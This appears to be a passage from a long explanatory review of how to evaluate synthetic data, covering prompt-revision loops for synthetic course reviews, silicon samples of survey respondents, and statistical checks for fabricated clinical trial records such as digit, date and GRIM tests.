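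But 80% of the real reviews lie in that range by definition, so a figure of 92% means that the synthetic lengths are bunched together. The longest of the 10,000 synthetic reviews had 273 words, so all of them were shorter than the longest tenth of the real reviews. Aperstein and Apartsin had limited the output for each review, and they defend such limits by arguing that real feedback forms have them too.

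### Revising the prompt after each test

Deleting bad records is wasteful if the prompt keeps producing them, so many developers revise the prompt instead. Aperstein and Apartsin did this before generating their full dataset of synthetic course feedback. They made the dataset to train and test programs that identify what students praise or criticise, because real feedback is usually private and expensive to label.

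For each review, a script drew one to three aspects of a course, such as workload or exam fairness, from a list of 20. It gave each aspect a negative, neutral or positive sentiment and added details such as the course name and a writing style. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote the review. The script's aspects and sentiments became the review's labels, whatever the model wrote.

Aperstein and Apartsin tested the prompt in three cycles. In each one, a language model labeled 60 OMSCS reviews, half of them synthetic, as real or synthetic and gave reasons for each label. An editing step then used the reasons for the correctly identified synthetic reviews to rewrite the instructions for the next cycle. Those reasons included polished prose and an even balance of praise and criticism. By the last cycle, the prompt contained instructions to write informal, uneven recollections.

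| | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 52% | 43% | 43% |
| Judge's average uncertainty (entropy, in bits) | 0.691 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Synthetic reviews detected, out of 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Real reviews recognised, out of 30 | 26 | 25 | 26 |

The last row is calculated from two counts in the paper, the number of correct answers and the number of synthetic reviews detected. It changes how the accuracy figures should be read, because the judge labelled nearly everything real, and a judge that always answers "real" will score 50% on any such test, however crude the synthetic reviews are. In the third cycle, it labelled only four reviews synthetic, and all four were real. Even in the first cycle, before any revision, it flagged five synthetic reviews and four real ones, so it showed almost no ability to tell them apart.

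The fall from five detections to none is the clearest sign of progress. With 30 reviews per cycle, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in 20.

Another test in the same paper gave a very different result. A language-model judge distinguished whole synthetic reviews from real ones with 93% accuracy. If half of the reviews were real, the total variation distance was at least roughly 0.86, by the bound 2 × accuracy − 1. The judge's accuracy on single sentences was only 60%. Individual sentences were fairly convincing, but the signs of synthetic text added up over a whole review.

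Aperstein and Apartsin also used MAUVE, a measure of similarity between collections of text on which 1 means identical. The synthetic sentences scored 0.23 against the OMSCS reviews. Two samples of real OMSCS text scored 0.98 against each other, and OMSCS text scored 0.63 against a different collection of real student feedback. The gap between synthetic and real text was much wider than the gap between the two real sources. Removing course codes, teachers' names and platform terms hardly changed it.

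### Labels that the text does not support

The judge in the three cycles checked only whether a review seemed real. It did not check whether the text expressed the aspects and sentiments in its labels, and a program trained on the dataset would learn from that match between text and labels.

The revisions may even have made the labels less accurate. The final prompt contains the instruction "Do not try to cover every aspect or balance praise and criticism". A real student would leave things out, but the dataset labels every review as if it covered each of its aspects with the sentiment that the script drew.

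To check the labels, Aperstein and Apartsin gave 250 reviews to GPT-5.2 with instructions to be strict. They also asked three people to read 300 reviews, selected to cover the full range of audit scores. Without seeing the labels, the readers marked whether each review expressed each aspect and with what sentiment.

| | GPT-5.2 | Three people (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 250 | 300 |
| Labelled aspects checked | 501 | 610 |
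| Aspect present in the text | 77% | 70% |
| Sentiment agrees with the label | 42% | 38% |

According to GPT-5.2, all the sentiments were right in only 21% of the reviews. In an earlier check of 25 pilot reviews, 32% of the sentiments agreed. Of the aspects that GPT-5.2 found in the text, about 55% had the right sentiment. With three possible sentiments, guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

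Aperstein and Apartsin call the 42% a lower bound, because a strict auditor may reject a sentiment that the review merely understates. Strictness alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the readers' figure was 38%, but the readers agreed only moderately with one another about sentiment, which will account for some of the mismatches. A more lenient model, GPT-4.1-mini, audited all 10,000 reviews. On average, it found the right sentiment for 58% of the aspects in a review, but in 22% of the reviews it found the right sentiment for none of them.

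We cannot tell how much the realism revisions contributed to the low rate, because the paper doesn't report an audit of the labels from each cycle. But the generator can do better. When Aperstein and Apartsin had GPT-5-nano write reviews for 150 prompts in a later comparison of models, 76% of the aspects had the right sentiment according to the same strict audit. A different selection of prompts or different settings might explain the gap.

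### A pattern fixed before the model wrote anything

Students who like a course tend to praise most things about it. In three collections of real feedback, between 50% and 72% of the reviews that mentioned several aspects expressed the same sentiment about all of them. In the labels of the synthetic reviews, the figure was 22%.

This happened because the script drew each sentiment independently. Two independent sentiments agree a third of the time, and three agree a ninth of the time. Given the dataset's mix of two-aspect and three-aspect reviews, all the sentiments should agree in about 24% of reviews. Rewriting the style instructions could not have corrected this, because the script had fixed the sentiments before the model received the prompt.

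Aperstein and Apartsin found this problem themselves and tried to fix it by first drawing an overall attitude for each review and letting the individual sentiments depend on it. Classifiers trained on the new data made smaller errors on the sentiments in two real collections. Aperstein and Apartsin also found that the synthetic aspects occurred together almost at random, whereas real students often mention related ones, such as course materials and organisation, in the same review. Correcting that did not improve the classifiers. A held-out statistic can expose a real difference that does not matter for a particular use, so a second test is needed to check whether it does.

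### Seven critics and their targets

*SynSmith*, by the same two researchers, Apartsin and Aperstein, describes a related system that automates much of this kind of revision. It runs in a loop. Seven critics, each a prompt or short program that looks for one kind of fault, check each batch of synthetic text and return specific complaints. A language model then rewrites the generator's prompt to address them. The main experiment ran three rounds of 16 customer-support messages, using GPT-4o-mini to generate the messages, rewrite the prompt, and run the critics that needed a language model.

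Several critics have explicit numerical targets. For two of them, the loop aims for 50% accuracy at telling real messages from synthetic ones, which is no better than chance. One classifies individual messages in a mixed batch. The other, the Pack Discriminator, compares a group of real messages with a group of synthetic ones, so it can detect repeated openings that wouldn't be apparent from any single message. In the terms used here, looking real to these critics is a target statistic.

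A third critic, the Mode Hunter, lists phrases that occur in the synthetic messages but in none of the real ones, and the next prompt bans them. The list reached about 12 entries in three rounds. After that, a search for the listed phrases would find few of them in the new output, whether or not the messages had become more natural. Many ordinary phrases would also qualify for the list, because a phrase had to appear in only one synthetic message and there were only a few dozen real messages for comparison.

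Critics can also create new artifacts. In one synthetic message from SynSmith, a customer asks about strange charges on an account and then mentions having had sushi for lunch. Apartsin and Aperstein explain that the critic responsible for diversity pushes the generator towards off-topic remarks. Some real customers ramble, but a dataset in which many customers mention lunch would be easy to recognise as synthetic.

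### Can a critic still count as evidence?

After the loop finished, Apartsin and Aperstein ran the critics again on the final batches. They used new random seeds and included a baseline in which the Pack Discriminator compared two groups of real messages. Its accuracy was 53% for SynSmith, 58% for a version with only three critics and 56% for the baseline. They concluded that SynSmith's messages were at least as diverse as real ones by this test.

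Including the baseline is better than reporting the accuracy alone. However, new seeds change only which messages the critic compares, not the features it looks for, and the loop had revised SynSmith's output for three rounds to remove those features. The version with three critics had not received the Pack Discriminator's feedback, so the comparison's design favours SynSmith. The difference was also small, about half the variation between runs.

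Another critic in the same audit, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, separated the synthetic messages from the real ones perfectly, which is the worst possible score for the synthetic data. Apartsin and Aperstein rightly give this result little weight, because they tested the classifier on the same messages it was trained on, and with so few messages such a classifier can separate almost anything. Testing it on unseen messages would have made this a proper classifier two-sample test.

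Once data has been revised to satisfy a critic, a good score from that critic adds little information, because the revision loop was built to produce it. A bad score is still informative, because the data failed despite revisions meant to make it pass. For example, 12% of CausalSynth's atypical cases failed after ten attempts with feedback, which was good evidence that Llama-3.1-70B struggled with them.

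Aperstein and Apartsin describe the three cycles in their work on course reviews as diagnostic rather than confirmatory, and say that the final one does not support a claim of equivalence. They had decided in advance that the judge's accuracy would have to lie within 10 percentage points of chance. The 95% confidence interval in the third cycle ran from 32% to 56%, which is too wide to fit within that range. Even with an accuracy of exactly 50%, they would have needed more than 90 reviews for the interval to fit. A larger sample would not have corrected the judge's tendency to answer "real", though.

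Stronger evidence comes from people or data that had no part in the loop. CausalSynth's verifier both decides which texts to accept and supplies the feedback, so its acceptance rate cannot be used to measure its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared its verdicts with 500 human judgments at several levels of strictness. At the normal setting, people found errors in 1.8% of the texts it accepted. This rose to 8.2% at a more lenient setting and fell to 0.8% at the strictest, but the strictest setting also rejected about 22% of the correct texts, which led to needless rewriting and made the final data less accurate.

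The best independent evidence for SynSmith is a test on real text that none of the critics had seen. Apartsin and Aperstein compared classifiers trained only on synthetic examples with classifiers trained on 10 to 30 real examples per category. The synthetic data did slightly better on film-review sentiment (an F1 score of 0.73 against 0.70), equally well on types of question (0.61 for both) and worse on bank customers' requests (0.88 against 0.95). These results show that the data were useful where real examples were scarce, but not that the extra critics made the data more realistic. In a related test that added synthetic bank requests to real ones, the versions with three and seven critics did about equally well.

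Aperstein and Apartsin tested the audit of the course-review labels in a similar way. They used GPT-4.1-mini's scores as a filter, trained one classifier on high-scoring reviews and another on low-scoring ones, and tested both on real feedback that people had labelled. Such a filter can change the mix of aspects or sentiments, as the acceptance formula predicts, so they paired each high-scoring review with a low-scoring one that had the same aspects, mix of sentiments, length band and level of formality. With 3,441 pairs, training on the high-scoring reviews gave a mean squared error in sentiment of 0.41, compared with 0.52 for the low-scoring ones, and the error was lower in all three runs.

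So evidence independent of the auditor's own opinion shows that the audit score measures something useful, but the score is still an imperfect guide to individual labels. GPT-4.1-mini had approved every label in the highest-scoring quarter of the readers' sample, yet for 21% of the labelled aspects in that quarter, most readers could not find the aspect in the text.

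## Simulated survey respondents whose averages match

Researchers who simulate surveys usually take respondents' attributes from real people, whereas Aperstein and Apartsin had a script invent the attributes of each record for their course reviews. The researchers turn a respondent's age, sex, education and perhaps politics into a short description, then ask a language model to answer a questionnaire as that person would. Doing this for everyone in a real survey produces a "silicon sample".

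*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt. The prompt describes a visit from an interviewer in Singapore in 2020, lists 14 attributes of the person (including job, religion, ethnicity and the language spoken at home), and then gives the questions.

### What a real profile brings with it

A silicon sample copies its respondents' ages, religions and jobs from the real survey, so both these values and the relations among them match. If people in one region are older and more religious, so are their synthetic counterparts.

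Using real people's profiles also helps the simulated answers match the real averages. Suppose 52% of voters are Democrats and 48% are Republicans, and nine in ten of each vote for their own party's candidate while the rest vote for the other party's. The Democrat then gets 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 51.6% of the vote. A program that simply assigns every voter to their own party's candidate will give 52%. It will also roughly match how the vote varies by age and region, since the real party labels already vary that way.

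Argyle and colleagues made the founding claim for this method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and reported that its political answers were related to one another much as real people's are. In one test, they gave GPT-3 all but one of a respondent's answers and asked it for the missing one. They measured how strongly answers were related with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the answers to two questions are unrelated and 1 when one answer determines the other.

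Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, recomputed the result and found a correlation of 0.72 between GPT-3's values and the human ones. But each GPT-3 value paired the model's answer to one question with the respondent's real answer to another, and the prompt had usually included that real answer. Matching the human values is harder for a silicon sample in which the model has to generate both answers.

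Bisbee and colleagues published the first detailed objection, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, in 2024. According to the summary in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), they found that synthetic answers varied too little, depended on the wording of the prompt and gave different regression results from human data. They also found that demographic attributes added little once the prompt contained a person's party and ideology.

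### Too little disagreement

The broadest recent test is SSDataBench, which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. They had 15 models generate data to compare with seven real datasets, including the US Census and the British survey Understanding Society. They checked five kinds of pattern:

- the distribution of single variables
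- relations between two variables
- predictions of an outcome from several variables
- the order of life events, such as marriage
- the relation between that order and people's other characteristics

When the prompts contained little information about each person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real populations to a few simplified types. Early results suggested that training the models further on social science data makes their output more realistic.

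Xie and colleagues judge simulated populations as a whole. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) notes that they explicitly reject predicting individual answers as the central test. That is reasonable for a user who needs only population figures, but the choice of figures matters because means can be nearly right when almost everything else is wrong.

Lam and colleagues used 27 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, which 2,012 people in Singapore had answered. They had GPT-5.4 generate 30 synthetic stand-ins for each person, once with a few questions per prompt, which they call slow sampling, and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt, which they call fast sampling. On average, the synthetic means were off by about 0.4 of the real standard deviation, with little difference between the two methods.

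The table shows five of the 19 moral questions under slow sampling. Respondents rated each behaviour from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| | Real mean | Synthetic mean | Real standard deviation | Synthetic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Fare evasion | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
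| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |

On theft, the synthetic mean is only a third of a point too low, but the synthetic respondents all gave the same answer. Seven moral questions and one about immigration had a standard deviation of 0.00 under both methods. The question about homosexuality kept the most variation, but its mean was among the least accurate.

Averaged over all 27 questions, the synthetic standard deviation was 24% of the real one under slow sampling and 23% under fast sampling. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a question with 24% of the real standard deviation has only about 6% of the real variance.

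The 24% is probably too low. Respondents answer in whole numbers, so answers with a mean of 1.44 have the smallest possible spread when 56% of them are 1 and 44% are 2. That gives a standard deviation of √(0.56 × 0.44) ≈ 0.50, but the published figure for fare evasion is 0.38. The most likely explanation is that Lam and colleagues averaged each person's 30 stand-ins before computing the spread. Such averages vary less than single answers, and a real survey has only single answers. For fare evasion, the corrected share would be at least 30% instead of 23%. The correction would not help with questions on which almost every stand-in gave the same answer.

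Wang measured the spread of answers to individual questions, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 people from each of 30 countries. For each question in each country, he divided the standard deviation of the synthetic answers by that of the real ones. With Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, the typical ratio was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on how he estimated it.

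He then reran the same prompts to see how much of the spread came from differences between the people described. About 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model produced about 36% of the human variance, so the 5% that came from differences between people equals roughly 2% of the human variance. More random variation would have brought the ratio closer to 1 without making anyone's answers more realistic.

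### Errors that cancel in the national figure

Verasight, an American survey company, has published several comparisons of silicon samples with human answers. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that in the first comparison, the silicon samples came within about four points of the human national percentages on common political questions but had many errors within subgroups.

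A subgroup error affects the national figure in proportion to the size of the group, and errors in opposite directions cancel. In this invented example, the model exaggerates the disagreement between two groups about a new tax:

| | Share of population | Real support | Synthetic support | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 5% | −25 |
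| Everyone | 100% | 54% | 56% | +2 |

The national error is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 points. Checking the overall spread would not expose the problem, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the percentage of yeses. The standard deviation is 0.498 at 54% and 0.496 at 56%.

The cancellation also depends on the mix of groups, which comes from the real profiles. In a region where group A makes up 30% of the population, real support is 42% and synthetic support is 30.5%, so the error grows from 2 points to 11.5. An accurate national estimate therefore doesn't show that the method is accurate for a particular region.

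Country averages can mislead in a similar way. Across Wang's 1,260 pairs of real and synthetic means (42 questions in 30 countries), the correlation was 0.82. But the questions use different scales, so a model could achieve a high correlation just by giving generally larger numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 than on a scale from 1 to 4. When Wang compared countries on one question at a time, the median correlation was 0.44.

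Most of that came from the country's name. With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more detail about the person did not consistently improve it.

Within countries, the model's synthetic answers barely reflected differences between individuals. The median correlation between a respondent's real and synthetic answers was at most 0.028, whereas a regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21. Averaging the real means of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well as the model's country means did, and came closer to the true level on 41 of the 42 questions.

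Qwen 2.5-7B is far behind current models, so these correlations may understate what a newer model could do. The comparison with neighbouring countries is still a useful check for any model, because a silicon sample that predicts no better than neighbouring countries do adds little to existing surveys.

### People who give the wrong combinations of answers

Lam and colleagues also checked whether the silicon samples reproduced the associations between answers found in Singapore. They computed Cramér's V for every pair of questions and correlated the synthetic values with the real ones. For immigration, the correlation was 0.28 under slow sampling and 0.42 under fast sampling. For the moral questions, it was 0.57 and 0.69. Resampling the real respondents gave a correlation of almost exactly 1.

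Fast sampling did better on both topics. It keeps the model's earlier answers in the context, while in slow sampling the prompts are linked only by the description of the person. But fast sampling exaggerated the link between views on casual sex and on sex before marriage, with a Cramér's V of 0.88 compared with 0.40 among real people. These comparisons leave out questions on which everyone gave the same answer, since Cramér's V is undefined for them. Only 78 of the 171 possible pairs of moral questions remained.

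Realistic pairs of answers would not guarantee realistic respondents, so Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared complete sets of answers in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They used 100 questions from each of two surveys, the US part of the World Values Survey and ANES, and grouped respondents who shared attributes, such as women in their thirties. Each of six models generated 100 simulated respondents per group.

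For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko found the synthetic person with the most similar answers and recorded the distance between them, averaged over the questions. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the real people whom the synthetic sample covers worst. They then divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. For example, percentiles of 0.25 and 0.20 give a ratio of 1.25. A second sample of real people should give a ratio of about 1.

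| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with real percentages and pairwise relations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six language models, corrected to the real percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Without correction, every language model did worse than a program that drew each answer independently. The comparison slightly favored the program, because it had the real percentages for each group and the models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore changed just enough of the synthetic answers to match those percentages. All six models then did better than independent draws. They evidently captured some of the relations between answers, but this helped less than a table of pairwise relations from the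 real data.

The models' scores improved only slowly as the sample grew. With 10,000 synthetic people per group, independent draws reached 1.003 on the World Values Survey, while the three language models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that size scored between 1.09 and 1.13.

Kumagae and Kaneko also found that an existing measure of relations between questions could not detect the problem. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it, and two halves of the real data scored 0.995. The measure uses only the percentages within each group. Shuffling the answers to each question among the women in their thirties, for example, would leave the score unchanged, even though most of the resulting people would hold strange combinations of views. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that the score stays the same, so the measure is useless as evidence about individuals.

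### Two models that kept more of the spread

The strongest evidence that language models can preserve variation comes from *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* by Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026). They used a 2024 election survey from Taiwan with 1,206 respondents. Each prompt contained one respondent's demographic details, their answers to 28 questions, and 14 new questions. They compared three open language models with a random forest (a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees) trained on about 960 other respondents.

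| | Answers exactly right | Synthetic standard deviation as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 46.6% | |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

Two of the three language models kept more of the variation than the random forest did. Ku and colleagues conclude that variation is lost partly because people are being predicted from limited information, and not simply because of a defect in language models. The low figure for logistic regression supports this conclusion, as does the contrast with Singapore, where GPT-5.4 had only demographic profiles and kept much less variation.

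The most important difference in design is probably the use of respondents' own answers. Someone's opinion of one party predicts their opinion of another far better than their age does. Similarly, Kumagae and Kaneko found that synthetic people became more realistic when the prompt included all of their earlier answers instead of at most three. This held for all six models on both surveys.

But the Taiwan prompts also contained the distributions of answers in the population, which Ku and colleagues included to give the models realistic starting points. These distributions don't show which person gave which answer, but they make the spread a target statistic, like the averages that Momosaki and colleagues put in their hospital prompts. Running the Taiwan prompts again without the distributions would show how much of the 0.84 and 0.85 depended on them.

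The random forest is also a weak benchmark for spread because it predicts the most likely answer. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement. Predicting "agree" for all of them is right 70% of the time but has no spread. Predicting "agree" for a random 70% of them reproduces the real spread but is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The table shows the same pattern of lower accuracy and more variation. A random forest that drew its answers from its own estimated probabilities would probably come close to the real spread too.

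The averages also combine very different results. For gpt-oss, the ratio was 0.32 on whether a strong leader should be free to ignore parliament and elections, but 1.24 on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. On the Taiwan question, the three models chose the right answer only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest, so the extra variation mostly didn't match respondents' actual answers.

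The models' accuracy is less open to these doubts. Without any training on Taiwanese respondents, Qwen3.5 was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. The gain is modest, but it is evidence that the model used the information it had about each person, because the overall distribution doesn't show which people depart from the majority.

### Choosing the set-up after seeing the result

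The choice of prompt can change the result even if the model and the people stay the same. Wang gave the answer scale for most questions as a bare range of numbers. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions whose scale ran in the opposite direction to the question. Describing the two ends of the scale in words stopped this. Wang reported both versions, but a researcher could easily try both and publish only the better one.

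Such a researcher would be acting as a generation loop, and the final match would partly result from the selection. Cummins measured how much room there is for such selection. He used 252 set-ups to simulate 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, one on whether the world is fair and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The set-ups differed in the model, the amount of demographic detail, how the questions were presented, and the settings for randomness or reasoning effort.

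Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. Among the synthetic people, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across set-ups, although the average was 0.21, close to the real value. One GPT-3.5 set-up gave a correlation of 0.24 when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was 1, but −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

Because a sample of 85 people is small, Cummins repeatedly split the real data into halves to see how much two human samples would differ. The halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the silicon samples differed from the real data (0.26). On average, 45% of the set-ups came closer to one half of the real people than the other half did, and at least one set-up did so in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who chose a set-up after seeing the results could therefore nearly always have claimed that a silicon sample was better than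 a second human sample.

Cummins also repeated the GPT-3 test by Argyle and colleagues with 500 people and 66 set-ups. In the 53 set-ups that produced enough usable answers, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original correlation of 0.72 was above the median, but this does not show that Argyle and colleagues searched for a set-up that would produce it.

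His main remedy is for researchers to write down, before generating anything, what the silicon sample is for, which human data they will compare it with, and which statistic they will use to judge whether it succeeded. Ideally, they should also list the set-ups they intend to try and register the plan publicly. Then the final comparison cannot influence the choice of model or prompt, so the statistic counts as held out. A plan offers less protection if its writer has already spent months testing prompts on the same public survey. Using new human answers collected after the plan was registered would be safer.

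Researchers who need human data to choose a set-up can choose it on one half of the data and test it on the other. Cummins tried this with both of his studies. For the 85 people, the best set-up gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the real value was 0.165. In the second half, it gave −0.02 when the real value was 0.357, so the match in the first half was mostly luck. With 500 people, the best set-up's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

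Neither precaution helps if the plan specifies the wrong statistic. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They measured how closely the synthetic answers resembled human ones and how accurately those answers reproduced the intervention's effect. The two were only weakly related, and choosing models or prompts for their realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

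## Fabricated clinical trial data under forensic examination

A fabricated clinical trial has no real counterpart to check it against, unlike a simulated survey, which an auditor can compare with real people's answers. Anyone who suspects a trial is fabricated therefore has to search its records for signs of fabrication. Statisticians had tests for this long before language models, because people invent data too. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and found false data in 44% and fabricated data in 26%, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review.

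### A trial with its result fixed in advance

In November 2023, the Italian researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare described how they had fabricated data for a clinical trial using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and a tool that let it write and run code. The fabricated trial compared two corneal transplants for keratoconus, which thins the cornea (the clear front of the eye). One replaces the full thickness of the cornea and the other only its front layers.

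The researchers specified how the results should differ, and GPT-4 returned records for 160 men and 140 women in which the partial transplant worked better. A real trial with 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results*. The dataset therefore matched the difference the researchers had specified, even though that difference was false.

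The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the records at the request of the journal *Nature*. Many patients had names that did not fit their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The eye measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken after it.

Matthias Wjst obtained the file from the Italian researchers and reported more problems in a Science Surf blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* Some operations were dated to weekends, visual acuity had only five different values, and no values were missing. Many patients were 17 years old, which may account for some of the ages ending in 7.

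Some of these signs also occur in genuine data. A name can seem to conflict with the recorded sex because Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. A file may have no missing values because its owner removed the incomplete records. The tests below require the same caution.

### Final digits

To test final digits, count how many values end in each digit and compare the counts with those expected if all ten digits were equally likely. Suppose that of 300 ages, 52 end in 7, 48 end in 8, and 25 end in each of the other eight digits. The expected count is 30 for every digit. The chi-square statistic squares each difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

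χ² = (22² + 18² + 8 × 5²) / 30 = 1,008 / 30 = 33.6.

With ten digits, the test has nine degrees of freedom. Chance alone gives a value above 16.9 one time in 20 and above 27.9 one time in 1,000, so these ages would be worth a closer look.

The test raises false alarms when the final digits of genuine data are not equally likely. Suppose a trial recruits people aged 18 to 35, with every age equally common. Two of these ages end in 8 (18 and 28), but only one ends in 7. With 300 participants, the statistic would average about 24, and most such trials would fail the test even though their data were genuine. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the expected counts from the actual age range.

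People also round numbers. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* reports on 11 American clinics where nursing assistants had learned to read blood pressure to the nearest even number. Zero should then have been the last digit in 20% of readings, but the figure was 32.8%. With automated devices it fell to 12.4%, compared with an expected 10%. Even then, readings of 138 were too common, perhaps because 140 is a widely used limit for high blood pressure. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* also found a preference for certain digits, and too many values of 62, in readings from pregnant women. If staff read the pressures by hand, evenly distributed last digits might be more suspicious than signs of rounding.

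The significance of a deviation also depends on the number of records. In a trial with 300 readings, 12.4% zeros would be unremarkable. In the 691,249 automated readings from the American clinics, the same percentage is more than 60 standard errors above the expected 10%. Very large genuine datasets will nearly always fail a digit test, so the size of the deviation is more informative than its statistical significance.

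*Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* shows how to estimate how many readings were affected by a preference for 0 and 5 as final digits. If patients reported their weights without rounding, 20% of the readings would end in 0 or 5, so any excess above 20% provides the estimate. The study used final digits because weights do not follow Benford's law, a pattern in some kinds of data where more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Most trial measurements do not follow it either, so it is a poor test for them.

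Using the wrong statistical test can also create a false alarm. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, recount how two researchers criticised statistical errors in medical papers based partly on final digits in *Nature*. The two had used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is meant for continuous quantities. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, reanalysed the digits with a suitable test and found no significant deviation.

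### Measurements before and after treatment

Patients who see better than others before an operation often still do afterwards. A program that generates the before and after values separately loses this correlation, as GPT-4o apparently did with height and weight among its surgical patients.

The test is to compute the correlation between the two measurements within each treatment group, because mixing the groups can hide a relation or create one. If two columns are independent, their correlation in a sample of *n* people will usually lie within 2/√*n* of zero, or about ±0.16 for a group of 150. A value in that range is suspicious if the correlation in real patients is 0.6.

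But real patients may not show such a correlation. Wjst did not expect a high correlation in the transplant trial, which is reasonable because a transplant replaces the tissue that caused the poor vision. Admission rules weaken the correlation further. If it is 0.6 among all patients and a trial admits only the half with worse vision, it falls to about 0.41, assuming normal distributions. The fairest comparison would be with the same correlation in a real trial of the same operations.

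A correlation can also be too high. Someone who invents a second measurement by slightly changing the first makes the two more alike than real measurements would be. According to the review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, statisticians look for this similarity in repeated measurements and also compare correlations across hospitals to find outliers.

Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, argue that some problems are visible only in individual records. A published table can sometimes reveal this one, though. The variance of the change is

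*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations before and after treatment and *r* is the correlation. If both standard deviations are 10, the change has a standard deviation of 14.1 when the measurements are unrelated and 7.7 when *r* is 0.7. A reader who has all three standard deviations can solve for *r*.

### Dates

Investigators can convert each date to a day of the week and count the weekends. Dates drawn at random fall on a weekend two times in seven, which would put about 86 of 300 planned operations on a Saturday or Sunday. This check can work even on a small trial, because 20 random dates would all fall on weekdays only about once in 800 attempts. Investigators can also check dates against public holidays and the recruitment period.

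Genuine records can contain weekend dates. Some clinics open on Saturdays, emergencies happen on any day, and in some countries the weekend is Friday and Saturday. Dates can also be misread. For example, 03/04/2022 was a Friday if it means 4 March and a Sunday if it means 3 April. To protect privacy, hospitals may shift each patient's dates by a random number of days before sharing records, which spreads genuine weekday appointments across the whole week. Others remove the dates altogether, and *Sharing individual participant data* notes that reviewers then cannot check whether the timing of events is consistent.

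### Recomputing derived values

The values in some columns can be calculated from others. A patient born on 10 June 1990 was 32 on 1 March 2023, so a recorded age of 33 is wrong. An auditor can recompute ages, body mass index and changes in a score, and look for contradictory records. *Endometrial scratching in women undergoing IVF/ICSI*, a joint analysis of fertility trials, checked for women recorded as having a live birth but no pregnancy, and rebuilt the published tables from the raw records.

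Recomputation can even work on a single published mean. If 28 patients have ages in whole years, their ages must add up to a whole number. A total of 1,266 gives a mean of 45.21 and a total of 1,267 gives 45.25, so a reported mean of 45.23 is impossible. This check is called the GRIM test. For means reported to two decimal places, it works only for samples of fewer than about 100.

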